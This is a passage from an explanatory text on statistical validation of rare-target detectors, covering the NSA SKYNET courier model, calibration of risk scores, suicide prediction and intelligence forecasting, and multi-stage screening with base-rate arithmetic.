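The sensitivity figure is on much weaker ground. Nobody can miss exactly half of seven phones, so a "50% miss rate" must stand for three or four phones found. If the forest found three, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 10% to 82%. If it found four, the interval runs from 18% to 90%. Even a perfect result would have settled little, since a detector that finds all seven could plausibly miss 35% of couriers in general. (The rule of three gives 43% here, but it is accurate only for samples larger than about 30.)

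These ranges make the PPV uncertain too. With 1,000 couriers, a sensitivity of 10% and 8,700 false flags would give a PPV of about 1%, while a sensitivity of 90% and 1,900 false flags would give 32%. The two figures are unlikely to be both at their worst or both at their best, but the test cannot rule it out.

The false positive rate also depends on the seven phones. The analysts set the threshold so that half of the couriers' phones scored below it, which means the middle score of the seven largely determined the threshold. If that score had been a little lower, the threshold would have dropped and more innocent people's phones would have passed it. The interval of 1,900 to 8,700 assumes a fixed threshold, so it understates the uncertainty.

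Another measure in the slides indicates how unstable the results were. The analysts calculated the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 ÷ rank over the couriers' positions in the list, so a phone in first place counts as 1 and one in tenth place as 0.1. A higher value is better. When the analysts added the extra training phones, the false positive rate improved more than twentyfold, but the mean reciprocal rank fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With seven courier phones, one in second place and six far down the list would give 1/14, and moving the first of these up to first place would double it. A test this sensitive to one phone is poor evidence that the forest got either better or worse.

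### Six of the top hundred

The analysts also judged the forest by ranking all 55 million phones and counting how many near the top were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had selected them for surveillance. They found 6 tasked phones in the top 100, about 46 times the 0.13 that a random choice would have given on average. They found 21 in the top 500, and took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

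Chance cannot explain the result. The 95% interval for 6 in 100 gives a lift of between about 17 and 97, so the forest was clearly detecting something that tasked phones had in common. But the analysts were looking for couriers, and "tasked" is a much broader label. If 0.13% of all 55 million phones were tasked, the NSA was watching about 70,000 of them, far more than any likely number of Al Qaeda couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, the tasked phones near the top of the list included those of people supposedly linked to Al Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency, and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

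Tasking means that an analyst once thought a phone worth watching, perhaps because of the same journeys that gave it a high score, so it doesn't prove guilt either. Agreement between the analysts and the forest may show only that the forest gives high scores to the behavior that analysts find suspicious.

The extra training phones may account for some of the 21 successes. Before the analysts added them, the top 100 included 1 tasked phone and the top 500 included 5. Phones that appear in NSA intelligence reports are likely to be tasked already, and a random forest gives high scores to the examples it trained on, so any of the extra phones left in the ranking would probably have counted as successes. The slides do not show whether anyone removed them.

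The other 94 phones in the top 100 were not tasked. The analysts presented untasked phones with "interesting travel patterns" as discoveries. Some may have been, but nobody had confirmed them, and the slides report no attempt to do so.

### Why a journalist scored highly

The slides name only one person, Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, who was then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. A phone that was probably his scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Some later accounts put him at the top of the entire list, but the slides do not support this.

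Zaidan had spent his career reporting on the Taliban and Al Qaeda. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received tapes of bin Laden's messages for broadcast. The slides don't break down his score, but a second NSA presentation, published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists the sort of behaviour the programme looked for, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, overnight stays, visits to airports, and using a phone only to receive calls. A reporter who meets militants in person has to travel to where they are, and is likely to have contacts who are careful with their phones.

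His slide also carried a watch-list number and the words "member of Al-Qa'ida", which probably came from an older file and not from the forest. Zaidan denied belonging to the group. "Our job as journalists is to reach out to everybody," he said in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015). Letters from bin Laden's house in Abbottabad support his denial. In August 2010, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a planned documentary, to offer any other suggestions only indirectly, and to keep him from interviewing the family, precautions one would not usually take with a member of one's own organisation. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had himself interviewed bin Laden, told The Intercept that by the NSA's standard "any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be suspect".

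Martin Robbins of The Guardian, who defended the analysts against their critics, counted Zaidan as a success because the forest was meant to find people who carried messages to and from Al Qaeda, and Zaidan was in contact with its leaders and broadcast their tapes. Robbins has a point, since Zaidan's phone was a good one to find if the NSA wanted phones that might lead it to bin Laden, who himself worried that someone might track the reporter to a meeting. But flagging Zaidan was correct only if the flag meant "in contact with Al Qaeda's leaders". The slide labeled him as working for Al Qaeda, which was false, and it gave no evidence for that label, the only one of the two that could begin to justify detaining him.

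The false positive rate for the whole population is almost no guide to the rate among people like Zaidan. Suppose that Pakistan has 1,000 reporters, aid workers and traders whose phones behave exactly as couriers' phones do. The forest would flag half of them, as it does couriers, producing 500 false flags. But a random test sample of 100,000 phones would include only about two of these people, and so only about one of these false flags. The false positive rate would be 0.008% for the whole population and 50% for this group. A flag would be no evidence that someone was a courier rather than a member of this group, because its likelihood ratio would be 1.

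A stricter threshold would not help either. It would remove ordinary people, who resemble couriers only by coincidence, but not the 1,000 look-alikes, who score as highly as the couriers do. If there were 100 couriers, look-alikes would outnumber them ten to one at every threshold, and the PPV could not rise above about 9%. The top of the list would therefore be mostly honest people with unusual jobs. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) warned that treating such newsgathering as evidence of terrorism could discourage it, especially in Pakistan, where reporters routinely interview militants.

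### Did the analysts test on their training data?

The best-known criticism of the slides came in 2016 from Patrick Ball, the director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, in the article by Grothoff and Porup. His main charge was that if the NSA trained and tested the model on the same records, its assessment of the model was worthless. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* repeats the charge.

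According to the slides, the analysts held out each courier's phone before trying to find it, which answers his criticism as far as the couriers go. But they counted phones rather than people. If one man had used two of the seven phones, the forest could have trained on one and found the other by his personal habits, which would be little evidence that it can find strangers.

The charge may hold for the 100,000 random phones, because the slides show that the analysts trained and tested on random phones, but not whether they used different phones for each. In a standard random forest, each tree trains on a sample that contains about 63% of the phones, and it learns that the random phones in that sample are not couriers'. A random phone that would have received 30% of the trees' votes for "courier" if it had not been in the training data might receive only about 11% if it had been. Reusing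 the phones would therefore hide many false alarms.

The analysts could easily have checked the claimed false positive rate, because they had scored all 55 million phones and only had to count how many passed the threshold. The slides do not include this count. Almost none of the phones can have belonged to couriers, so dividing the count by 55 million would have measured the false positive rate directly, with hardly any sampling error. A count near 4,400 would have confirmed the claim, and one near 50,000 would have refuted it.

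The analysts also reused the same seven couriers to compare six versions of the detector, four using averages and two using random forests. Choosing the best of the six favours whichever version happens to suit those seven phones. The gap between 43% and 0.18% is too large for this kind of luck to explain, but the best version's true error rate is probably somewhat higher than the analysts' chart shows.

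Ball's narrower criticism, made to SC Magazine, holds up better. He called random forests a good method but said the NSA's training examples were too few and unrepresentative, and its validation inadequate. Verhelst and colleagues make the general case for the complaint about too few examples. If each of 80 features were true of half of all phones, six courier phones would agree on two or three of them by chance. Holding out the seventh phone partly guards against such chance patterns, since a rule based on coincidence will often fail to find it.

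The seven couriers may not be representative, because the NSA knew only those whom someone had already caught or identified. More careful couriers may behave differently, and retesting the random forest on the same seven would not show how many careful couriers it missed.

### Did anyone die because of a flag?

Grothoff and Porup's headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Robbins replied that the slides describe an experiment, and that no document shows its results being used to make a list of people to kill. The analysts called their findings preliminary. Robbins added that couriers are useful alive, because they lead to their employers. The CIA found bin Laden by tracking a courier, partly through the courier's phone calls.

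Other evidence supports this. In the second presentation, the courier models are one of many analytical tools listed, and a "human in the loop" evaluates the results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* compares Ball's criticism with Robbins's reply and concludes that the programme was more likely one source among several than the sole means of choosing targets. Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim as speculation, noting that he had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had then tried to kill.

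The flags may still have played a part in some strikes. The programme was secret, so the lack of documents is weak evidence that they didn't, and Robbins conceded that he could not prove a negative. Just Security also pointed out that an unreliable source can do harm even when it is one of several, depending on how much weight officials give it. But the slides do not support the claim that SKYNET killed thousands, which assumes that every false flag led to a missile strike.

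Robbins wrote that a false-positive rate of 0.008% would mean about 15,000 people wrongly classified, which he agreed would be "pretty bloody awful" as a kill list. He applied the rate to Pakistan's whole population, then more than 180 million. The NSA scored about 55 million phones, so the same rate gives about 4,400 false flags. Neither figure is an exact count of people, since some people share a phone and others carry several.

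### What an adequate validation would need

Before testing the detector, the analysts would have had to write down what they meant by a courier and fix the model and the threshold. They would also have needed many more couriers, each a different person, whom the NSA had identified through something other than their travel, such as an arrest or an informant. Ideally, the NSA would have identified them after it finished building the detector, because that is closest to how the detector would be used. If a detector finds 50 out of 100 such couriers, the interval for its sensitivity is 40% to 60%, which is precise enough to be useful.

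Measuring false alarms requires counting flags across the whole population and separately testing the detector on innocent people who are likely to resemble couriers, including journalists, aid workers, long-distance traders and lorry drivers. If the detector flagged none of 300 such people, the rule of three would imply that it flags fewer than about 1% of them.

The most informative check is to investigate a random sample of the flags, as the Israeli army reportedly did with its Lavender system. This measures the PPV directly, without guessing the number of couriers. If investigators looked into 100 of the 4,400 flagged phones and established that none belonged to a courier, they could conclude that at most about 3% of the flags were right. They should also receive some unflagged phones, without being told which they are, because someone who expects to find a courier is more likely to treat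 an overnight trip as evidence. Phones they cannot resolve must stay in the count as unresolved. Leaving them out, or counting a tasked phone as a confirmed one, would inflate the measured PPV.

An agency that knows of only seven couriers cannot measure its detector's sensitivity with any precision, and more computing power will not change that. Without identifying more couriers, it can still count its flags, test the detector on look-alikes and follow up a random sample.

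## Checking that a score means the probability it states

Many systems give each person a probability instead of a plain flag. An official who reads "90%" will probably assume that nine out of ten people with that score are targets. This is true only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

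### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores separate targets from non-targets, even if the scores are wrong as probabilities. A system can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. In the imaginary country where 1 person in 100,000 is a courier, a system that gave everyone a score of 0.001% would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it could not tell couriers from anyone else. A system that gave every courier 99% and everyone else 98% would separate them perfectly but be poorly calibrated, because 98% is far too high a probability for someone who is not a courier.

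Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a case from British medicine. Two tools estimated a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776. Doctors traditionally considered a risk of 20% high. The first tool was well calibrated and put 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above that threshold. The second had the slightly better AUC but overestimated risk and put 206 above the threshold, so it would have sent nearly twice as many men for treatment.

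### Comparing scores with outcomes

The usual check is a reliability diagram, also known as a calibration curve. Testers group people with similar scores, then plot each group's average score on the horizontal axis and the share who turned out to be targets on the vertical axis. If the system is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high. Sometimes the high scores are too high and the low scores too low, usually because the model has learned chance patterns in its training data.

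A much weaker test compares the average score with the overall rate. Suppose a system gives 600 people in the imaginary country a score of 90% and gives everyone else scores so small that they add up to only ten expected couriers. The system predicts 550 couriers in total, which is the correct number, so it passes the test. But if only 6 of the 600 are couriers, a score of 90% means a 1% chance. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, several studies showed only that the averages matched but described the result as if they had shown something stronger.

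Expected calibration error, a common summary of the diagram, can also hide the problem. It is the average gap between scores and outcomes across the groups, weighted by the number of people in each, so zero is perfect. In the example it is about 0.00002, because nearly all of the 55 million people have scores close to zero and are not couriers. Nikolopoulos reports a similar concern that standard scoring rules for probability forecasts may give too little weight to the extremes. Someone deciding whether to act on a score of 90% needs only the part of the diagram near 90% and the number of people it is based on.

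### Correcting for a changed base rate

Developers often train a model on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, because data with almost no targets gives the model little to learn from. Its scores are then probabilities for a population in which half the people are targets.

Bayes' theorem in odds form shows how to correct them. In the training data, the odds behind a score are the strength of the evidence about that person (a likelihood ratio) multiplied by the prior odds, meaning the odds of picking a target at random. In the real population the evidence is equally strong but the prior odds are different. So the correction is

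corrected odds = odds from the score × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Suppose the model gives someone a score of 99%, which is odds of 99 to 1. The old prior odds were 1 to 1. If 1 person in 10,000 is a target in the real population, the new prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 1%.

| Score from a model trained on half targets | Odds | Probability where 1 person in 10,000 is a target |
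|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.09% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 50% |
| 99.999% | 99,999 to 1 | 91% |

If rounded to whole percentages, the last three scores would all appear as 100%, although the corrected probabilities run from 9% to 91%. Some models cannot produce these scores at all. In a random forest with 500 trees, the highest score short of a unanimous vote is 99.8%, which becomes about 5% after correction. A unanimous vote scores 100% and stays at 100% after correction, which is not a believable probability.

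The correction works only if the original scores were well calibrated in the training data and only the share of targets has changed. Targets and innocent people must each still look like their counterparts in the training data.

### What resampling does to the scores

Resampling means changing the mix of cases on purpose. Random undersampling discards non-targets until the two groups are the same size. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial targets by blending the features of similar real ones. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested both on five public datasets, using random forests and another method that combines many decision trees.

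On average, SMOTE raised the expected calibration error only slightly, from 0.052 to 0.061, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. The largest increase was in the dataset with the rarest class, where 34 of 2,417 cases were positive and undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Nearly all of that error was overestimation, so the average score must have been about 40% in data where 1.4% of cases were positive. A developer might never notice the overestimation, because resampling slightly improved the F1 score, a common measure of how well a model finds the rare class.

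Liu attributes the extreme result mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 cases left after undersampling. A model trained on another balanced sample of that size did just as badly. But half of that sample was also positive, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of too few cases from the effect of a false base rate. The false base rate alone could explain most of the error, since the formula above would turn a score of 40% into about 1%.

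Recalibration can repair much of this damage. Developers set aside some cases with known outcomes, compare the scores with how often the event happened, and fit a curve that converts old scores into new ones. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. In Liu's tests, these methods cut the error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021 and 0.025. Liu concludes that recalibration also corrects the effects of undersampling, but tested it only on SMOTE models.

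The base-rate formula did not fix the SMOTE models. In a separate comparison, the error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu suggests this is probably because SMOTE changes what the targets look like as well as how common they are. The NSA's analysts may have done something similar when they added phones from reports containing the word "courier" to their training data. If those phones behaved differently from real couriers' phones, adjusting for the base rate could not correct the scores.

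Recalibration also uses up scarce cases. Liu set aside 30% of the training data for it, so an agency with seven known couriers would have to set aside two. The rarest class in Liu's tests made up 1 case in 71, a far larger share than couriers make up in any country.

### Why recalibration cannot strengthen a weak score

Pollanen proves that recalibration leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged as long as it keeps people in the same order. Suppose a system flags everyone with a score of at least *t*, and a function *f* recalibrates the scores so that higher old scores always become higher new ones. The people who scored at least *t* are exactly those who now score at least *f*(*t*), so a threshold of *f*(*t*) flags the same people. The shares of targets and non-targets flagged therefore stay the same, and so does the likelihood ratio, which is the first share divided by the second.

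Isotonic regression is a partial exception, because it gives the same new score to some people whose old scores differed slightly. Officials can then no longer set a threshold between those people, and they gain no better thresholds.

Recalibration can therefore make a weak score's probabilities accurate, but it can't make the score better at distinguishing who will be violent. Only about one in nine of a typical pretrial tool's flags for violence will be right, however a developer rescales its scores. Pollanen proposes printing that figure on risk reports, with a warning that a flag does not mean the defendant will be violent.

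### Why nobody can check the highest scores

A reliability diagram is hard to produce for very rare targets because there are few to observe. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people who had the event and 200 who did not. Ebrahim (2026) explains in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* that statistical tests that compare groups also become unreliable when a group contains too few expected events. To observe 200 targets among people with a score of 1 in 10,000, an agency would have to find out whether each of 2 million such people was a target.

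High scores are even harder to check because so few people have them. Suppose an agency investigates 20 people with scores of 90% and finds that 18 are targets. That matches the score exactly, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 68% to 99%. By the rule of three, to show that a score of 99% is not too high, the agency would need to investigate about 300 people with that score and find that all of them are targets. That is more than half the couriers in the imaginary country.

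Acting on a forecast can also destroy the evidence needed to check it. A person whom the police detain cannot attack anyone, so nobody learns whether he would have. Pollanen acknowledges the same problem in courts, where researchers can see reoffending only among defendants whom judges release. The detained defendants were probably more dangerous, so the true base rate may be higher than the recorded one. But even if it were 6% instead of 3%, flags would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be right half the time, which is still well above what current tools achieve.

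### When people change their behaviour

Even a well-checked score can be inaccurate in a new population. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blocked heart arteries, developed at 18 centres where 31% of the patients had the condition. Researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The base-rate formula would have raised the scores for Innsbruck, but they were already too high there, and too extreme. The patients differed in ways other than the base rate. Researchers improved the calibration by re-estimating the model on the new patients.

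War is likely to cause larger changes. A model trained on peacetime records may treat night journeys, new phones, long absences from home and trips to the border as signs of a courier. When fighting drives families from their homes, many innocent people do all of these things at once. Suppose this raised the false positive rate of the NSA's detector from 0.008% to 0.08%. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers and the detector still caught half of them, its PPV would fall from 10% to about 1%, but the scores on the screen would look the same as before.

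The couriers may change their habits too, and the number of people working for an armed group may rise. These changes move the true probabilities in different directions, so nobody can tell in advance whether the old scores are too high or too low. The agency would have to investigate a new sample of people to find out, which is hardest to do during a war.

### What suicide prediction has achieved

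Suicide is probably the rare human behaviour whose prediction has been tested best, because researchers can compare predictions with hospital and death records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, but only 6% to 17% of the people they flagged went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. These figures may be too high, because the reviewers generally used each study's best model and longest follow-up period, and judged most of the studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias.

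The reviewers also worked out how a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled results, would perform in different groups.

| Population and outcome | Base rate over one year | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

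Some studies report much higher PPVs because the outcome was common among the subjects they chose. In one study of 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47% had harmed themselves and 90% of the flags were right. The likelihood ratio was 10.4. With the same ratio, about 14% of the flags would be right at a base rate of 1.5%, which the reviewers give for self-harm in the general population.

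Other reviews show how much the choice of outcome matters. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* summarises a review of models from five countries. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80 but a PPV of 1% or less. *Methods and interventions to predict and tackle suicide risk* describes another review with an average PPV of 41%, but it covered a range of suicide-related outcomes, some probably much more common than death.

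In Spittal and colleagues' table, a 2023 study of mental health outpatients, with 3.75 million records, has a likelihood ratio of about 850 for suicide within 90 days. That is so far from the table's other results that it needs checking, but even if it is correct, 86% of the flags were wrong.

The pooled likelihood ratios in the review were between 6.5 and 9.9, while the NSA's courier test implied a ratio of 6,250. The tasks differ, since a courier is already using his phone in unusual ways and a suicide has not yet happened. But the suicide researchers knew the outcomes of hundreds of thousands of cases, and the NSA had seven couriers. When an agency reports such a high figure, an overseer has good reason to ask for the outcomes behind it.

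### How well intelligence analysts judge probabilities

Human estimates need the same test. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a number out of ten, and outside experts later judged whether the event had happened.

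The results were very good, with an AUC of 0.94 and 94% of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. On average, the stated probabilities were about 13 percentage points away from the actual rates. This was mostly because the analysts were too cautious, as events they thought likely happened more often than they said and events they thought unlikely happened less often. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely".

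This is better evidence than most agencies can offer, but it does not cover rare events. The variation in outcomes implies that either about 40% or about 60% of the forecast events happened. The lowest nonzero probability an analyst could give was 1 in 10, so the study cannot show whether analysts can tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, although the results remained good when they allowed for these.

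Mandel and Barnes's proposed remedy would be risky for rare targets. They cut the average gap to about 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, and one version of the adjustment turned every "one in ten" into zero and every "nine in ten" into certainty. This worked on the same forecasts they had used to tune the adjustment. But an official who treated nine in ten as certain would have no reason to look for the one person in ten for whom the forecast was wrong. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts.

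The base rate also affects how impressive a forecaster's score looks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074, and the best model in *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* scored 0.023. The model's published error rates imply that only about 2.7% of the adolescents had attempted suicide, so giving each of them a probability of 2.7% would have scored 0.026. Always giving the base rate would have scored 0.240 on the analysts' questions. Compared with using the base rate alone, the model reduced the error by about a tenth and the analysts reduced it by more than two-thirds.

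### The estimates before the Abbottabad raid

In spring 2011, American officials had to decide whether Osama bin Laden was living in the walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where they had tracked his suspected courier. Miller reported in *CIA spied on bin Laden from safe house* that a small CIA team watched the compound for months and used informants to build a "pattern of life" portrait of the people inside. Satellite images showed a man who walked up and down the courtyard most days but never left. According to Newsday, government analysts put his height between 5 feet 8 inches and 6 feet 8 inches. Bin Laden was at least 6 feet 4 inches tall, so the estimate fit him and many other men.

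*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates President Obama heard of the probability that bin Laden was in the compound. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, most people said about 80%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. The lowest figures, 30% or 40%, came from a "red team" whose job was to challenge the evidence. The compound could also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. "We are all looking at the same things," Morell said later, and he thought the differences came from past experience. His own caution came from the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons nine years before.

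Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he could have done better by averaging. If someone believes that 40% and 80% are equally plausible, the only consistent estimate is 60%. Similarly, estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%. The red team's figure deserved less weight because its members were told to be sceptical. *The Point Of Probabilities* argues that Friedman and Zeckhauser misread Obama, because his complaint shows he did not mean 50/50 as an estimate of the odds.

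Averaging gives one number, but it cannot show whether that number is well calibrated. To check that, Obama would have needed to know how often the team leader had been right when he was 95% sure, and Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence organisations seldom keep such records. The raid found Bin Laden, but this one success did not settle whether the higher estimate was right, because finding him was only 2.4 times as likely if the true chance was 95% as it was if the true chance was 40%.

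## Adding further evidence before acting

Defenders of data mining have a strong reply to the objection that most flagged people will be innocent when targets are rare. They say no competent agency would act on a single search of a population. It would check the flagged people a second time and perhaps a third, and each check would clear more of the innocent. How well this works depends mainly on whether the later checks repeat the mistakes of the first.

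### Screening in stages

Ted Senator, who had helped build a system for detecting improper stock-market trading, argues in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009) that no credible designer would build a one-stage system, because anyone in the field would know it could not work. He describes a first stage that analysts tune to miss as few targets as possible, followed by stages that rule out innocent people by using data that cost more or need a stronger legal justification.

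Senator's example has 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people. One classifier that is 99.9% accurate would flag about 100 innocent people for every terrorist. Senator then supposes that analysts first select a high-risk 5% of the population, in which terrorists are ten times as common, and apply two independent classifiers, one 99% accurate and the other 99.9%. If "ten times" means ten times the national average, these 15 million people include 1,500 terrorists. The first classifier flags 1,485 of them and about 150,000 innocent people. The second keeps nearly all of the 1,485 terrorists and only about 150 of the innocent people, so about 91% of the people still flagged are terrorists.

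This system never screens the 1,500 terrorists outside the high-risk group, so Senator relies on links between people to find them. Investigators who catch one member of a terrorist group can trace the rest. If each of five members independently has a 50% chance of being caught, all five escape only 1 time in 32.

Taipale's testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), gave a more concrete example. An agency might start with all frequent-flyer accounts, select those shared by several people, and then narrow these to accounts linked to a suspected terrorist, for example by a phone number. Only the remaining people would face an intrusive investigation, perhaps after a judge had approved it. Most people would drop out at the first stage, when the agency knows least about them, so the method also limits the loss of privacy.

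Taipale and Senator both opposed acting on the flags alone. Taipale wanted agencies to use them only as a reason to investigate further, never as proof of guilt or an automatic trigger for serious consequences. Senator wrote that agencies rarely if ever rely on a pattern match for any consequential action, and that they should not do so.

### Using links between people

Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, in *Information Awareness* (2003), used a simulation to test the value of links between people. Congress was then debating Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that critics expected to search Americans' records for terrorists. The three computer scientists, whose work the Pentagon partly funded, said they were neither defending nor attacking any particular system. They thought the usual criticism wrongly treated each person as unconnected to everyone else.

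Their main simulation had 5,000 people in 1,000 groups of five, and each group had a 2% chance of being a terrorist cell. Each person had four links to others, such as phone calls or payments, and on average half of these led outside the group. On the first pass, a program scored everyone separately. The scores varied at random, but the terrorists' average was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's. On the second pass, each person's new score was the average of their first score and the first scores of everyone they were linked to.

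The second pass did better at every threshold. An innocent person with an unusually high score mostly has neighbours with ordinary scores, who pull the average down, while a terrorist with a low score has accomplices who pull it up. A rough calculation from the same settings suggests that, at a threshold that catches half of the terrorists, the first pass would flag 6.7% of innocent people and the second about 3%, which would raise the PPV from 13% to about 25%.

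That PPV depends on the 2% base rate, which is far too high for a real population. Jensen and colleagues note that even extremely high estimates put potential terrorists at fewer than 1 in 10,000 people in the United States. At that rate, only about 1 in 600 of the second-pass flags would be correct. With these simulation settings, links improve a score by a factor of two or three, but searching a whole country would require a much larger improvement.

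The three also tried collecting links only for the 2% of people with the highest first scores and for those close to them. The results were somewhat worse, but the program needed complete records on only about 10% of the population.

They acknowledged that the method offers almost no advantage against someone who acts alone. It also assumes that first-pass errors fall at random across groups, which they called "almost certainly false for many specific cases". Linked people tend to have a lot in common besides guilt or innocence. For example, the members of a family of long-distance traders would all get high scores for travel, and averaging those scores would increase the program's confidence about each of them.

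### Starting from a suspect or from a pattern

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that agencies should start from people they already suspect. Their main example was the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA learned in March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it had linked to a terrorist planning meeting in Malaysia, had flown to Los Angeles. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the phone book in San Diego, where he lived with Khalid al-Mihdhar, another suspect from the meeting. Several hijackers shared addresses, a credit card or a frequent-flyer number with others. In late August 2001 the FBI assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent as a routine lead.

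Jonas and Harper admit that this is partly hindsight, since many innocent flatmates share an address and a phone number. But because the two men had attended the meeting, investigators had a reason to look at their flatmates that they did not have for other people's flatmates.

Starting from a suspect raises the base rate. Suppose a known courier regularly phones 50 people, two of whom are couriers too. The base rate among his contacts is 1 in 25, so a further check needs a likelihood ratio of only 216 for 90% of its flags to be right, compared with almost 900,000 for a search of the whole imaginary country. The advantage shrinks as investigators move further from the suspect. If the contacts of those 50 people number 2,500 and include four couriers, the base rate falls to 1 in 625.

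Starting from a pattern gave much poorer results. Soon after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched for people in America whose ethnicity, religion and other characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. His list had 1,200 names, including five of the hijackers. That is a far higher share than in the general population, but more than 99% of the people on the list were not hijackers. Asher also made the list when he already knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated.

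The National Research Council describes a similar search that the German police ran in two stages. Their profile, based on the hijackers, was of Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, lived legally in Germany and came originally from one of 26 countries. About 32,000 people matched it. The police compared these matches with a list of about 4 million people who had relevant skills or access, such as pilots and workers at airports and chemical plants. That left 1,689 possible "sleepers", or terrorists living quietly until an attack. After a year of investigation, the police had not identified any sleepers. They did arrest seven suspected members of a cell in Hamburg, but none of them fitted the profile.

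The second list came from different records, so the second stage did not simply repeat the first, but it added little. A pilot's licence is weak evidence that a young man is a terrorist. The second stage kept about 1 in 19 of the people who reached it, so its likelihood ratio could not have been much above 19 even if it had kept every sleeper.

The National Research Council had little doubt that searches starting from a suspect were useful. It thought pattern searches would probably bring minimal benefit where an agency had neither known cases to learn from nor a suspect to start with, though it supported more research. Taipale objected that the two methods are ends of a spectrum. He said that attacks are rare, but the steps that lead up to them, such as identity theft and buying weapons, are common enough for programs to learn from. That is true, but most identity thieves are not terrorists,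 so a program that finds identity thieves does not show which of them are terrorists.

Senator agreed with Jonas and Harper that pattern searches were unlikely to be useful as a first step in screening a whole population, and concluded that following connections from known subjects "matters more". Both sides therefore accept that patterns are more useful for sorting people already under suspicion than for finding new suspects in the general population. Following connections has limits too, since anyone who had traced bin Laden's contacts would have reached Zaidan, the journalist.

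### When the second check repeats the first one's mistakes

Two stages can meet even a very demanding standard if their errors are independent. Suppose that in the imaginary country, where 1 person in 100,000 is a courier, the first stage has a likelihood ratio of 5,000, because it flags half of the couriers and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. The second stage has a ratio of 200, because it passes 90% of couriers and 0.45% of innocent people. The odds form of Bayes' theorem multiplies them:

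final odds = starting odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

The starting odds are 1 to 99,999, and the two ratios multiply to 1 million. The final odds are about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

This is correct only if the two stages are conditionally independent, meaning that among innocent people, and separately among couriers, being flagged by the first stage must not change the chance of being flagged by the second. The second ratio has to describe the people who reach the second stage. A developer who measures it on randomly chosen innocent people is testing the wrong group, because the first stage has already removed most of the ordinary ones and left those whose routines look like couriers' routines.

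Suppose the second check uses the same travel records as the first. It still passes 90% of the couriers, but it also passes half of the innocent people the first stage flagged. Its likelihood ratio at this stage is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, instead of 200.

| | Couriers | Innocent people | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 275 | 5,500 | 4.8% |
| After an independent second stage | 248 | 25 | 91% |
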